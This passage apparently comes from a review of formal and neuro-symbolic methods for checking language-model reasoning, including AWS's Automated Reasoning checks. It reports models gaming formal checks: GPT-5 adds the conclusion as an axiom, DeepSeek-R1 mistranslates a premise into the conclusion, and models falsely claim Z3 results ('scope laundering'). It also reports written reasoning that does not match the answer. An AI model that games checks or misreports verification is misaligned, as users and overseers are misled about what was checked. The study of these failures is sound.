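The value of common knowledge depended on the test. ProofWriter's rules often conflict with facts about the world, so adding such facts caused clashes and lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 95.5% to 89.5%. On arguments that models had written in answer to everyday questions, it helped. Those arguments came from REVEAL, a collection in which people have labeled whether the reasoning is logically correct. It is a more direct test of a reasoning checker than counting right answers. The table compares FoVer's accuracy, in percent, with that of the same model when it simply judged the argument itself:

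| Source of the questions | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with FoVer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with FoVer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 55.0 | 74.2 | 64.2 | 78.3 |
| StrategyQA | 79.2 | 59.2 | 75.8 | 68.3 |

MuSiQue's questions are precisely worded and concern specific facts. On their own, the models rejected many valid arguments in this dataset, sometimes because they confused logical validity with factual truth. FoVer recognized more of these arguments as valid. StrategyQA's wording is vaguer, and 28% of the programs GPT-4o wrote for it didn't run. Pei and colleagues counted those as wrong, but accuracy among the programs that ran was 82.6%.

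VeriCoT and FoVer wait until the model has finished. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, instead check each step before the model writes the next one. If a step scores too low, the model receives a report of the failure and tries again from that point. The score is:

score = λ × fidelity + (1 − λ) × verification

Here λ sets the balance between fidelity and verification. Fidelity is 1 if the step's assumptions are consistent, come from the original premises rather than from the question, and include only acceptable common sense. Otherwise it is 0. A language model still judges whether the common sense is acceptable. Verification is 1 if the solver finds that the conclusion follows, and 0 if it finds that the negation follows or if it can't read the formula. If the solver establishes neither, the step gets partial credit, on the grounds that the problem may be too hard for the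 solver. As defined, that rule could also give partial credit to a conclusion that the premises neither prove nor disprove.

Without LogicTrack, GPT-5-nano answered every ProofWriter question correctly, yet 24.6% of its steps failed verification. Some of those steps may have been sound but badly translated for the solver. With LogicTrack, the share fell to 21.5%, and GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 79.9%. For Gemini 2.5 on SARA, though, the share of unverified steps rose from 55.0% to 68.4%.

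It isn't clear how much of LogicTrack's benefit comes from the solver. On SARA, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 60.3% without LogicTrack, 71.0% with the fidelity score alone, 73.2% with the solver's score alone and 73.2% with both. Adding the solver's score to the fidelity score had a larger effect on the reasoning steps, reducing the share that failed verification from 37.2% to 10.8%.

### Checking answers against an ontology

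An ontology can supply premises that people have fixed in advance, so the model doesn't have to propose any. Magaña Vsevolodovna and Monti (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Models through Neuro-Symbolic Integration and Ontological Reasoning*, built a small prototype around an ontology of engines and their parts. A simple statistical classifier matches the model's sentence to one of a list of logical statements. The program adds that statement to the ontology and uses HermiT, a reasoner for OWL ontologies, to check whether the result is consistent. If it isn't, the program turns HermiT's explanation into a new prompt.

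HermiT rejected two of the four reported test sentences, "Battery causes failure of oil engine" and "Battery does not cause failure of electric engine". It accepted the two attributing an oil engine's failure to a piston and an electric engine's failure to a motor. The researchers simulated the model's corrections by hand, so the experiment shows that the parts of the pipeline work together but not that a language model would respond to the feedback.

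The larger problem is that the pipeline validates every answer that is consistent with the premises. Given the hospital premises, it would reject "Mara is a contractor" but validate both "Mara is paid hourly" and "Mara is not paid hourly". It can therefore catch contradicted conclusions but not undetermined ones. Also testing whether the answer's negation is consistent with the premises, as a three-way verdict requires, would fix this.

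The ontology also needs axioms that rule out false claims. One example axiom in the paper states that a battery causes failure in some electric engine. Under OWL's open-world assumption, this doesn't rule out a battery causing failure in an oil engine too. Rejecting that claim requires further axioms, such as one stating that batteries cause failure only in electric engines and another stating that no electric engine is an oil engine.

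Some researchers use an ontology to give the model better premises, but don't check whether its conclusions follow from them. In *Beyond Statistical Parroting*, Babaei Giglou, Burbach and colleagues (2025) put the axioms of a well-known teaching ontology about pizza into the prompt and asked models 51 questions about it. They report that this made the answers more accurate.

### Proofs that need no translation

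In mathematics, a model can write its argument in a formal language from the start, so nobody has to translate the steps. One such language is Lean, a programming language with a built-in checker that accepts a proof only if every inference is correct. Lean can also list the axioms that a proof depends on, which makes it hard to slip in an assumption such as the one about agricultural labor.

Lean users share mathlib, a large library of definitions and proved theorems that they can use as premises. Feng and colleagues say the main difference between VeriCoT and an earlier method, which used a theorem prover to judge mathematical reasoning, is where the premises come from. The earlier method tied every statement to mathlib, which limited it to mathematics. No comparable library covers benefits rules or cell biology, so VeriCoT has to extract its premises from ordinary text.

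If a mathematics problem is written in English, someone still has to translate it into a theorem in Lean, and a correct proof of a misstated theorem doesn't solve the original problem. But a person can check one statement against the original far more easily than they can check a long chain of formulas.

Part of this approach can work outside mathematics. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) gives a model premises already written in Lean's notation. The model has to write each inference as a single formula, name the rule it used and cite fewer than five premises or earlier steps. The steps then need no translation, but someone must translate the premises beforehand.

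### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

A model's written chain of thought may not be what led it to its answer. Hu, Yang and colleagues cite *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023) on this point. GPT-4's answer about platypuses didn't match its written reasoning, which found no evidence either way, while the answer was "false". If the model in VeriCoT often kept its answer and rewrote the argument so that it passed the checker, that could also explain the effect of revision, but the experiment didn't test this.

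For a single conclusion, this may not matter. If the premises are true and every step is valid, the conclusion is true however the model reached it. It matters more when someone uses the check to decide whether to trust the model. A hospital could rely on a verified argument that Mara is not a contractor. But if the model reached that conclusion by associating nurses with staff jobs, the same association could lead it to the wrong answer about a nurse who works for an agency.

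## Entailment checks in commercial use

An ontology supplies premises that a checker would otherwise have to invent, but someone has to write the ontology. Many organizations already have rules written in ordinary English, such as refund policies and staff handbooks. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a service that turns such a document into formulas and tests whether a chatbot's answers follow from them. The service, Automated Reasoning checks, is part of Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, a set of safeguards for applications built on language models.

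AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* announced the feature in December 2024. The preview had no separate verdict for conclusions that the policy left open. AWS's *Prevent factual errors from LLM hallucinations with mathematically sound Automated Reasoning checks*, a demonstration from that time, explains that a "Valid" result came with a list of unstated assumptions the answer needed to hold. An open conclusion could therefore pass as valid. By the general release in August 2025, such answers had their own verdict.

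*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, nearly all of whom work at AWS, describes how the service works and reports tests of it. The paper was first posted in November 2025 and calls the service ARc.

### From a policy to a verdict

A language model reads the policy one passage at a time and writes variables and rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives an example with three variables: whether an employee works full-time, how many months they have worked, and whether they are eligible for parental leave. The rule is:

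(isFullTime ∧ tenureMonths > 12) → eligibleForParentalLeave

The program then merges variables from different passages that seem to mean the same thing, and warns about unused variables and contradictory rules. A person can review the result in structured English. This English comes from fixed templates rather than a language model, which could misdescribe a formula.

When the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the exchange into premises and a conclusion. Suppose an employee writes, "I'm full-time and I've been here for 18 months. Can I take parental leave?" and the chatbot replies that they can. The premises are isFullTime and tenureMonths = 18, and the conclusion is eligibleForParentalLeave. A solver confirms that the conclusion follows from the premises and the rule.

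Premises can come from the chatbot's answer as well as from the question, and the solver treats them as true. If the employee never mentioned their length of service and the chatbot supplied the 18 months, the conclusion could still pass the check.

The solver can't detect a mistranslation, so three language models translate the exchange independently and ARc compares the results. A translation with premises P and conclusion C gets a confidence score equal to the share of the three translations that entail P → C without contradicting P. (Translations that contradict P are excluded because they would entail "if P, then anything".) For example, if two models translate an answer as "entry is not allowed" and one as "entry is allowed", the two versions score 2/3 and 1/3. By default, ARc accepts only a score of 3/3.

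A solver compares the formulas, so those that look different but mean the same thing count as agreeing. LINC's vote on verdicts can hide translations that differ in meaning but happen to lead to the same verdict.

ARc then returns one of seven findings for each claim. In the table, M stands for the policy's rules and ⊨ means "entails". ARc uses the first finding whose condition holds:

| Finding | Condition |
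|---|---|
| TooComplex | the text or its translation exceeds the size limit |
| TranslationAmbiguous | too few translations agree |
| NoTranslations | the policy's variables can't express the text |
| Impossible | M ⊨ ¬P (the rules contradict the premises) |
| Invalid | M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C (the conclusion is contradicted) |
| Valid | M ∧ P ⊨ C (the conclusion is entailed) |
| Satisfiable | neither C nor ¬C follows (the conclusion is undetermined) |

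The last four are the outcomes of the two consistency tests. ARc tests for Impossible before Valid, which keeps it from approving whatever a chatbot says about a customer whose case triggers conflicting rules. It reports the rules responsible for an Invalid or Valid finding, and for a Satisfiable finding it gives one situation in which the conclusion is true and one in which it is false.

Invalid and Satisfiable are easy to confuse. An and colleagues' instructions for a language model illustrate Invalid with a policy that gives parental leave to employees with at least a year of service, and an answer telling someone with three months of service that they qualify. As an if-then rule, however, the policy doesn't cover people with less than a year, so the conclusion is undetermined. Calling it Invalid denies the antecedent, unless the policy lists every ground for leave. A solver would return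 Invalid only if the policy had a second rule that nobody with less than a year of service is eligible. ARc withholds approval either way, but the feedback would differ.

A Valid finding also covers only what the translation captured. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* warns that "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" might pass if the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake. The service reports its findings without blocking anything, and the company's own software then shows the answer, rewrites it or asks the user for more information.

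### A visit to the park

An and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented policy for a park:

- Admission is $50, or 75% of that in the low season.
- Visitors over 65 get a 40% discount, but any discount adds a $10 processing fee.
- Visitors can pay up to half the fee in credits worth $1 each, which they buy in fives for $3. Using credits caps the discount at 25%.
- A 10% tax applies to the final expense.

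A visitor over 65 asks the chatbot whether they can visit in the low season with $35.40. The chatbot answers that this is not enough.

| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the discount | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Paid in credits | none | $15 (bought for $9) |
| Paid in cash | $32.50 | $23.125 |
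| Spent before tax | $32.50 | $32.125 |
| Spent after tax | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

The visitor is 35 cents short without credits but has about 6 cents left over with 15 credits. The credits save $6, while the smaller discount adds $5.625 to the fee. ARc returns Satisfiable and gives one situation in which the visitor uses no credits and can't get in, and another in which they use 15 and can.

An and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, to judge the same answer, and both called it valid. Both models correctly calculated $35.75. They then considered the deciding rule but guessed its effect, dismissing credits because of the smaller discount without calculating what a visit with credits would cost.

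"Satisfiable" is arguably too lenient a verdict on the chatbot's answer. The visitor asked whether they *can* visit, and they can if they buy credits, so "not enough" is false in the ordinary sense. ARc's formulas don't include "every" or "some", so they can't express "there is some number of credits that makes this affordable". They treat the number of credits as an unknown fact about the visit, and the answer is true for some values and false for others.

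The verdict also depends on what "final expense" means. An and colleagues apply the tax to the $32.125 that the visitor spends. If the tax applied to the full $38.125 fee, the visit with credits would cost $35.9375, and the chatbot would be right that $35.40 is not enough.

### What the 99% measures

To test ARc, An and colleagues used ConditionalQA, a collection of questions about 59 policy documents, with answers that hold only under stated conditions. They took 377 correct answers and made 172 incorrect ones by removing necessary conditions, reversing conclusions or merging contradictory answers. They also included 14 questions that the documents don't answer. ARc judged all 563 items three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions. Its rules came straight from the language model, and no person had reviewed them.

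Their main measure is what they call soundness:

soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals / all decisions)

A finding of Valid counts as an approval, and any other finding counts as a rejection. ARc made 10 wrong approvals, so its soundness was 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4%. It made 169 correct approvals, so its precision was 169/179, or 94.4%. But it had 1,131 chances to approve a correct answer, so its recall was only 14.9%.

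The next table compares ARc with LINC and with language models that read the document and judged the answer themselves. Figures except the counts are percentages. The last two rows show what two trivial strategies would have scored.

| Method | Correct approvals | Wrong approvals | Soundness | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4 | 94.4 | 14.9 | 42.4 |
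| ARc, single translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4 | 92.2 | 28.0 | 50.2 |
| Three model judgments agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2 | 92.4 | 32.4 | 52.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with reasoning | 622 | 49 | 97.1 | 92.7 | 55.0 | 67.0 |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 99.9 | 98.7 | 6.6 | 37.4 |
| Approve nothing | 0 | 0 | 100.0 | n/a | 0.0 | 33.0 |
| Approve everything | 1,131 | 558 | 67.0 | 67.0 | 100.0 | 67.0 |

A checker that approves nothing has perfect soundness, and LINC comes close to this, since it failed to produce a verdict in 696 of the 1,689 cases. A checker that approved as many answers as ARc but picked them at random would have a soundness of about 96.5%. An and colleagues acknowledge that a checker can raise its soundness by abstaining, which is why they also report recall.

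They chose soundness because it measures how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval, which is what a company buying the service for a chatbot with thousands of conversations a day wants to know. Precision measures how far to trust an answer that ARc has approved, which would matter more to a customer who has just read one. In this test, about one approved answer in 18 was wrong. Precision should be higher for a chatbot that is usually right. If only one answer in ten were wrong and ARc's error rates stayed the same, about 98.7% of its approvals would be correct.

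An and colleagues also argue that a rejection isn't a failure, because the company can revise the answer or pass the question to an employee. In this test, 85% of the correct answers would have needed this extra work.

Most of ARc's lead in soundness comes from approving so little. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning made 671 approvals, of which 92.7% were correct. Discarding three quarters of those approvals at random would give a soundness of about 99.3% and a recall of about 13.8%, almost the same as ARc's. The difference in precision between the two systems is too small to mean much, particularly because each item appears three times and ARc's 10 wrong approvals could involve as few as four items. Unlike the language model, ARc can provide the rules behind each verdict for an auditor to recheck.

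AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), the announcement of the general release, advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". In An and colleagues' test, ARc detected 14.9% of the correct responses, and its accuracy in the usual sense was 42.4%. Only its soundness reached 99%. AWS doesn't explain in the announcement how it measured accuracy, and "up to" could refer to a better result on a carefully reviewed policy, so the figure may come from another test. But a reader would probably take it to mean that the service recognizes nearly all correct answers, which the published results don't support. AWS repeated the claim in June 2026 when it extended the service to Sydney.

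AWS argues that small error rates matter at this scale. Faye (2026), in *AWS executives*, reports on AWS Greenlight, a service announced in December 2026 that applies automated reasoning to the rules and tools of AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. An AWS vice president gave the example of an airline that handles 100,000 rebookings a day, where a 1% error rate could strand 1,000 travelers. If ARc checked 100,000 answers with the same mix of right and wrong as the test, a soundness of 99.4% would mean about 590 wrong approvals. Greenlight checks an agent's rules in advance instead of translating each answer, so ARc's results don't show how well Greenlight works.

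### An airline's refund policy

Reviewing the rules can improve the results considerably. An and colleagues turned Ryanair's refund policy into formulas, then had people spend several hours correcting a copy. They tested both versions on 62 statements and answers taken from the policy, a language model and three people. The uncorrected version approved 11 of the 44 correct items and 2 of the 18 incorrect ones. The corrected version approved 20 of the correct items and none of the incorrect ones.

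Soundness rose from 96.8% to 100%, and recall from 25.0% to 45.5%, but the sample was small. A checker that wrongly approved 15% of incorrect answers would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 18 of them. The reviewers also held back only about a third of the tests, having run some of the others while correcting the rules.

One of the faults they found shows what the Impossible finding is for. Early in the document, the policy states that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated get no refund. Much later it lists exceptions, including passengers whom the airline refused to let board. The language model had translated the two passages separately:

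1. (didFlightOperate ∧ ¬didPassengerTravel) → ¬isRefundEligible
2. deniedBoarding → isRefundEligible

These rules are compatible for most passengers, but they conflict when someone is refused boarding and the flight leaves without them, because rule 1 denies the refund and rule 2 grants it. Together, the rules entail that no such passenger exists. When a test answer correctly stated that a passenger in this position could get a refund, ARc returned Impossible and listed both rules. Adding the exception to rule 1 fixes the conflict.

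Other problems were in the policy itself. It offers a possible refund for departures delayed by at least five hours, but doesn't specify whether a passenger who took the delayed flight can claim it. Logic can't settle that, so someone at the airline has to decide. In an interview with Werner (2026), *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust*, Cook, an Amazon vice president and co-author of the paper, says that among the field's biggest challenges is getting groups of people to agree on what their rules mean. He adds that contradictions can go unnoticed until they try.

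AWS has since automated part of the work. Its *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes a procedure that finds changes that would make a policy pass the customer's own tests. A policy changed this way will pass those tests, so the customer needs new ones to find out whether the rules have improved.

The findings can also help a chatbot correct its answers. An and colleagues collected customer policies from six businesses, had people review the rules, and let a language model revise every answer that ARc didn't approve, using ARc's feedback. After three rounds, the share of Valid answers had risen from 9% to 46%. Over as many as five rounds, the success rate depended on the original finding:

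| Original finding | Became Valid |
|---|---|
| Invalid | 83.3% |
| Satisfiable | 68.8% |
| NoTranslations | 40.0% |
| TranslationAmbiguous | 24.6% |
| Impossible | 0.0% |

Most of the overall gain comes from Satisfiable answers. For these, the feedback gives one situation in which the answer is true and one in which it is false, so the language model can add the missing condition, as in "not enough, unless you buy credits". The model can't fix an Impossible answer by rewriting it if the rules are at fault, as they were for the passenger refused boarding.

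ARc itself judged whether the revised answers were valid, so the 46% doesn't show how many were correct. VeriCoT's revisions often produced a more acceptable argument for the same answer, and ARc's could do the same. A separate experiment on ConditionalQA is somewhat reassuring. It included the 14 questions that, according to human annotators, the documents don't answer. After up to ten rounds of revision, ARc had approved an answer to one of them. A panel of three language model judgments had approved answers to nine, and three other methods based on language models had each approved answers to all 14. ARc again approved few answers overall, 23.6% of all the revised answers compared with the panel's 77.6%, but even allowing for that, repeated revision was less likely to get an unsupported answer approved by ARc.

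### Errors that nobody planted

An and colleagues created their incorrect answers by editing correct ones, and they warn that real mistakes may look different. Reviews of what language models write in ordinary work give some idea of the differences. For an entailment check, it matters how many of the errors are unsupported inferences and how many are invented facts.

Reporters often need to find answers in large collections of documents. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) gave three tools up to 300 news articles, court filings and academic papers about the proposed US ban on TikTok. Twelve of the 40 answers contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT (with GPT-5) and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 13% for NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites its sources.

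A few of the errors were made-up quotations, but most were interpretations that the documents didn't support. The tools described an article as written for a general audience when nothing in it indicated its readership. They also dropped attributions, turning a senator's opinion about the dangers of TikTok into a statement that TikTok is dangerous. A senator's claim doesn't entail that the claim is true, so the conclusion is undetermined. A check could catch this error if the formulas recorded who said what. Hagar and colleagues don't count the two kinds of error separately, and only one of the researchers labeled the answers.

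In medicine, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had doctors review 1,469 pieces of advice that GPT-4o gave to clinicians in Kenya in 2024. Fifty of them (3.4%) contained hallucinations. The doctors' comments allowed the researchers to sort 30 of these:

- In 14, the model had misidentified a drug or misread an abbreviation. For example, it took "FGC", which meant "fair general condition", for female genital circumcision.
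- In 8, it had misinterpreted a measurement, as when it flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal although the patient was in Nairobi, about 1,800 meters above sea level.
- In 8, it had contradicted the clinician's notes, according to the researchers.

Their example of a contradiction is advice stating that a patient had no signs of dehydration when the notes didn't mention hydration at all. Strictly, the notes neither support nor contradict that statement, so a checker that looked only for contradictions would miss the error. The model seems to have treated the record as complete, a closed-world reading that is reasonable for a departures board but risky for medical notes. The error with the oxygen reading is different because the model read the number correctly but apparently judged it by a standard for lower altitudes, which is an imported premise.

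The doctors found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of the responses, more than twice the number that contained hallucinations. Unsuitable medication and overlooked diagnoses were the most common problems, and a response can have either without misstating anything in the notes.

*Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* includes a clear case of an unsupported inference. A model summarizing a simulated patient record wrote that the doctor had raised the dose of a diabetes drug "due to worsening control". According to the record, the doctor raised it because the patient was tolerating the drug well, and the test that would have shown worsening control had not yet taken place. Since the model reported the dose change correctly, a reviewer who checked only the drug and the dose would have missed the unsupported explanation.

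In *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, Nakano and Imura (2026) compared 11 summaries from a Japanese hospital with the patients' records and found 19 hallucinations. They classified six as fabrications and the rest as other errors, such as mistakes about context or causes. Five of the six fabrications were serious enough to affect a patient's care, compared with five of the other 13 errors, though the sample was small.

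*Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of research on medical hallucinations, cites a study by Kim and colleagues that attributed more than 64% of these hallucinations to limits in reasoning rather than missing knowledge. The review advises caution because the figure comes from one study and one dataset. These audits suggest that unsupported inferences account for a substantial part of errors in real use, but they do not show what share an entailment check would catch.

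Single conversations can show how such errors unfold. *Generative AI Confidently Wrong*, a note on a York University website, describes an exchange with a paid version of ChatGPT in July 2026. The subject was a disjunctive syllogism, an argument of the form "A or B; not A; therefore B". ChatGPT made three mistakes:

- It failed to recognize two statements as contradictory, although the user had stipulated that they were.
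- It offered ∃x(x = x), "there is something identical to itself", as an unproblematic translation of "something exists". In standard first-order logic, every situation contains at least one thing, so this formula is always true and can't express a claim that might have been false.
- It confused whether the premises were true with whether anyone had shown them to be true.

The user repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether the argument was sound, meaning valid with true premises. ChatGPT gave a qualified yes, then no, then yes again, although it had received no relevant new information. It corrected its mistakes only when the user challenged them.

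This one conversation was published because it went wrong, so it is not evidence of how often ChatGPT makes such mistakes. It does show that entailment checks can't settle whether an argument is sound. A solver would have confirmed at once that the argument is valid, but ChatGPT kept changing its answer about soundness, which also requires true premises.

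## Errors the checks make when they turn language into logic

A solver's verdict applies to the original text only if the formulas mean the same thing as the text, and the solver can't check this because it receives only the formulas. Automatic translation into a formal language is called *autoformalization*. In *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization*, Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues distinguish equivalence in meaning from the automated tests used in its place. A bad translation can pass these tests, and the solver will then reason correctly from the wrong premises.

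### A badge rule translated two ways

Take the rule "staff may enter only if they hold a badge". If everyone under discussion is on the staff, the correct formula is:

∀x (MayEnter(x) → Badge(x))

It makes a badge necessary for entry, but it doesn't make a badge sufficient. A translator who reverses the condition writes:

∀x (Badge(x) → MayEnter(x))

Now anyone with a badge may enter, whatever else the building requires. The reversal changes the verdict on two simple inferences about Lee, a member of staff:

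| Inference | Correct formula | Reversed formula |
|---|---|---|
| Lee holds a badge, so Lee may enter | undetermined | supported |
| Lee holds no badge, so Lee may not enter | supported | undetermined |

With the correct formula, the inference from having a badge has a countermodel in which Lee has a badge but hasn't done the safety training that the building also requires. The reversed formula rules out that situation. This one mistake makes the checker both accept a hallucinated inference and reject a valid one. The solver's output doesn't reveal the mistake, because the reversed formula is grammatical and consistent with the facts about Lee.

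People make this mistake too. *Finding Common Mistakes In Modelling With Mathematical Formalisms Using LLMs* (Killich, Vehlken and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the frequent errors of computer science students, who often turn "Bob only goes if Celine does" into "Bob goes if Celine does".

Small inconsistencies in naming can also change a verdict. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) gives the example of a model that translates the same verb as *like* in one formula and *likes* in another. A solver treats these as unrelated properties, so an inference that depends on connecting them fails. In the survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) argue that choosing the vocabulary and translating the sentences are separate tasks, and that studies which merge them are hard to compare.

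### Background facts that nobody wrote down

Suppose a thief took Lee's only badge this morning and nobody has replaced it. Most people would conclude that Lee may not enter. A translator might produce the correct badge rule and the fact BadgeStolen(Lee), and the solver would still return "undetermined". Nothing in the formulas connects having a badge stolen with not holding one, so there is a countermodel in which Lee has lost the badge and holds it anyway. The inference passes once someone adds the missing fact:

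∀x (BadgeStolen(x) → ¬Badge(x))

The translation contained no false statement, but the checker made a reasonable inference look like a hallucination.

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) describes a case from FOLIO. A premise states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the proposed conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics, which were held in Tokyo. The proof needs a rule that whoever won the most medals in the host city won the most at the event. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translate the problem into Lean and then, in a separate call, prove the conclusion without changing the translation.

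GPT-5 translated the premise about Tokyo correctly and couldn't complete the proof. It then added the conclusion as an axiom, but reported "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the same premise as if it were already about the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. The proof was trivial, and the answer, "true", matched the answer key. Grading only the answers would have marked GPT-5 wrong and DeepSeek-R1 right, even though only GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully.

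GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 such attempts (three at each of 303 problems). In 59 of the 105 cases that Kim and colleagues classified, it added the conclusion itself as an axiom. Comparing the formulas before and after the proof exposes these additions, but not a mistranslation made at the start, which was the usual source of DeepSeek-R1's errors. A language model that reviewed the translations missed the mistranslation about Tokyo and another in which "a design by Max" became a design that Max adores.

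When the models translated and proved in one call, without instructions to reach a particular answer, 94% to 98% of their "true" and "false" answers were right, compared with 70% to 91% with separate calls. Across all the single-call tests, the reviewing model examined 124 wrong answers and judged the translation faithful in 95. A correct proof from a faithful translation can give a wrong answer only if the premises conflict, so many of the 95 must involve faulty answer keys, conflicting premises or mistranslations that the reviewer missed. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025) argues that flaws in FOLIO and a similar collection may have led researchers to misjudge how well models translate.

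Some mistranslations produce statements that are especially easy to prove. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the theorem that, roughly, an unbroken curve over a closed interval has a highest point. If the translator swaps the order of "there is" and "for every", the formula states only that for every point there is a point at least as high, which is trivially true because each point is as high as itself. Lean accepts the proof, but the proof doesn't show that the curve has a highest point.

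### Three ways to judge a contract

Wang and colleagues, who relabeled the confidentiality agreements under the strict definition of entailment, also used them to compare three ways of judging a conclusion:

- In *direct judgment*, a model reads the clause and the conclusion and labels the pair, following the annotators' guidelines.
- In *reasoning over formulas*, the model translates both into formulas and reports the label that a solver run should give.
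- In the *Z3* condition, the researchers actually run the model's code through the solver.

The table gives each method's accuracy in percent. Always answering "neutral" would score 48%. The last column is the share of cases in which the model's code was still unusable after three repair attempts.

| Model | Direct judgment | Reasoning over formulas | Z3 | Unusable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 74.5 | 0 |
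| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4 | 64.2 | 45.3 | 23.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 | 65.3 | 60.3 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1 | 69.1 | 48.3 | 15.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9 | 58.6 | 42.1 | 28.7 |

Writing formulas helped Claude a lot, helped Qwen and Llama a little, and slightly hurt the other two models. Longer instructions don't explain the gains, because all five models did worse than with the plain guidelines when they received the formalization instructions but had to give a label directly.

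Z3 scored lower than the models' own reasoning over formulas in every row, partly because Wang and colleagues counted unusable code as a wrong answer. Without those cases, its accuracy would be about 64% for GPT-OSS, 59% for DeepSeek and 57% for Qwen. These figures may overstate Z3's accuracy, since the clauses that produced unusable code were probably harder. Claude's result is also uncertain, because the misclassifications listed for it under Z3 add up to 12% of the examples, but an accuracy of 74.5% implies 25.5%.

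The methods differed more in the kind of error than in the number. In direct judgment, the most common error for every model was to call a neutral conclusion entailed, which happened in 12% to 30% of all examples. With Z3, that error fell to between 1% and 13%, and the most common one was to call an entailed conclusion neutral (5% to 27%). Models rarely confused entailment with contradiction (under 4% of examples for every model and method), but they had trouble judging whether a clause was strong enough to settle the conclusion.

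DeepSeek called entailed conclusions neutral in 26% of examples when it reasoned over its own formulas, compared with 10% when it read the text, so the solver isn't the only source of the caution. The formulas probably omitted assumptions that a reader of the clause would supply.

Formulas can add content that isn't in the text, as well as omit content that is. One clause in the study requires each party to return materials on request. The question was whether the recipient may keep some confidential information after returning or destroying it. The translation included permissions and obligations that survive the agreement, none of which appear in the clause. Wang and colleagues had told the models to write down the assumptions that contracts normally carry. This instruction prevents omissions, but it may also encourage models to invent terms.

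The models also reported solver results that they hadn't obtained. Wang and colleagues use the term *scope laundering* for cases where a model attributes a label of entailment or contradiction to Z3, but running the code gives "neutral". The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen, though Qwen's rate was 28.6% when unusable code was excluded. Some of these labels may have been right, because a model can use the text of the clause to supply information missing from its formulas. But the labels were still falsely attributed to Z3, and a lawyer who relied on one would believe that a solver had checked it.

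### Translating the same sentence several times

If there is no correct translation to compare with, a checker can translate a sentence into logic repeatedly and look for disagreement. Hall and Eiers (2026) built a system called VERIMED on this idea in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* and tested it on 64 safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine, which filters the blood of patients whose kidneys have failed.

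Claude Sonnet 4.6 translates each requirement five times, with settings that encourage variation. The solver Z3 then compares the translations in pairs, searching for a state of the machine that one translation allows and the other forbids. If no such state exists, the two translations are equivalent. Otherwise, Z3 returns one.

VERIMED flagged 12 of the 64 requirements. Two of them limit how much air may pass a sensor in the bloodline. The limit is 0.2 mL when blood flows at "0 to 200 mL/min" and 0.3 mL at "200 to 400 mL/min". The translations treated a flow of exactly 200 mL/min differently. If both ranges include it, both limits apply at once. An engineer could easily miss this, but the solver returned the exact value that caused the problem.

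The system then shows the disagreements to the model, which rewrites the requirement until all five translations agree. Here the model put 200 in the lower range. This choice is stricter and probably sensible, but the original text doesn't specify which range includes 200, so the engineers who review the rewritten version still have to decide.

Another rewrite shows how a system can reach agreement by changing the meaning. The original requirement states that a pump delivers anticoagulant "at the set rate or set volume". The new version states that it does so "at exactly the set rate". The translations now agree, but delivery by volume has disappeared. (The published table lists 14 different translations of the original sentence, although the method makes only five, so its counts may be unreliable.)

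Translations can also agree on the wrong meaning. Suppose a model reverses "only if" in 10% of its translations. If the mistakes were independent, three translations would all reverse the same rule only once in 1,000 rules. But if the mistakes came from the wording, the model might mistranslate the same tenth of the rules every time, and all three translations would agree on the wrong formula. Real errors probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Amazon's threefold translation has the same weakness.

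Translating the formula back into English doesn't remove the error. When the model translated all 64 hemodialysis formulas into English and back, each result was equivalent to the original formula. The reversed badge rule could pass the same test, because it would become "staff who hold a badge may enter", which translates correctly into the same wrong formula. Measuring the similarity between the original and reconstructed sentences might not help, because the two use nearly the same words.

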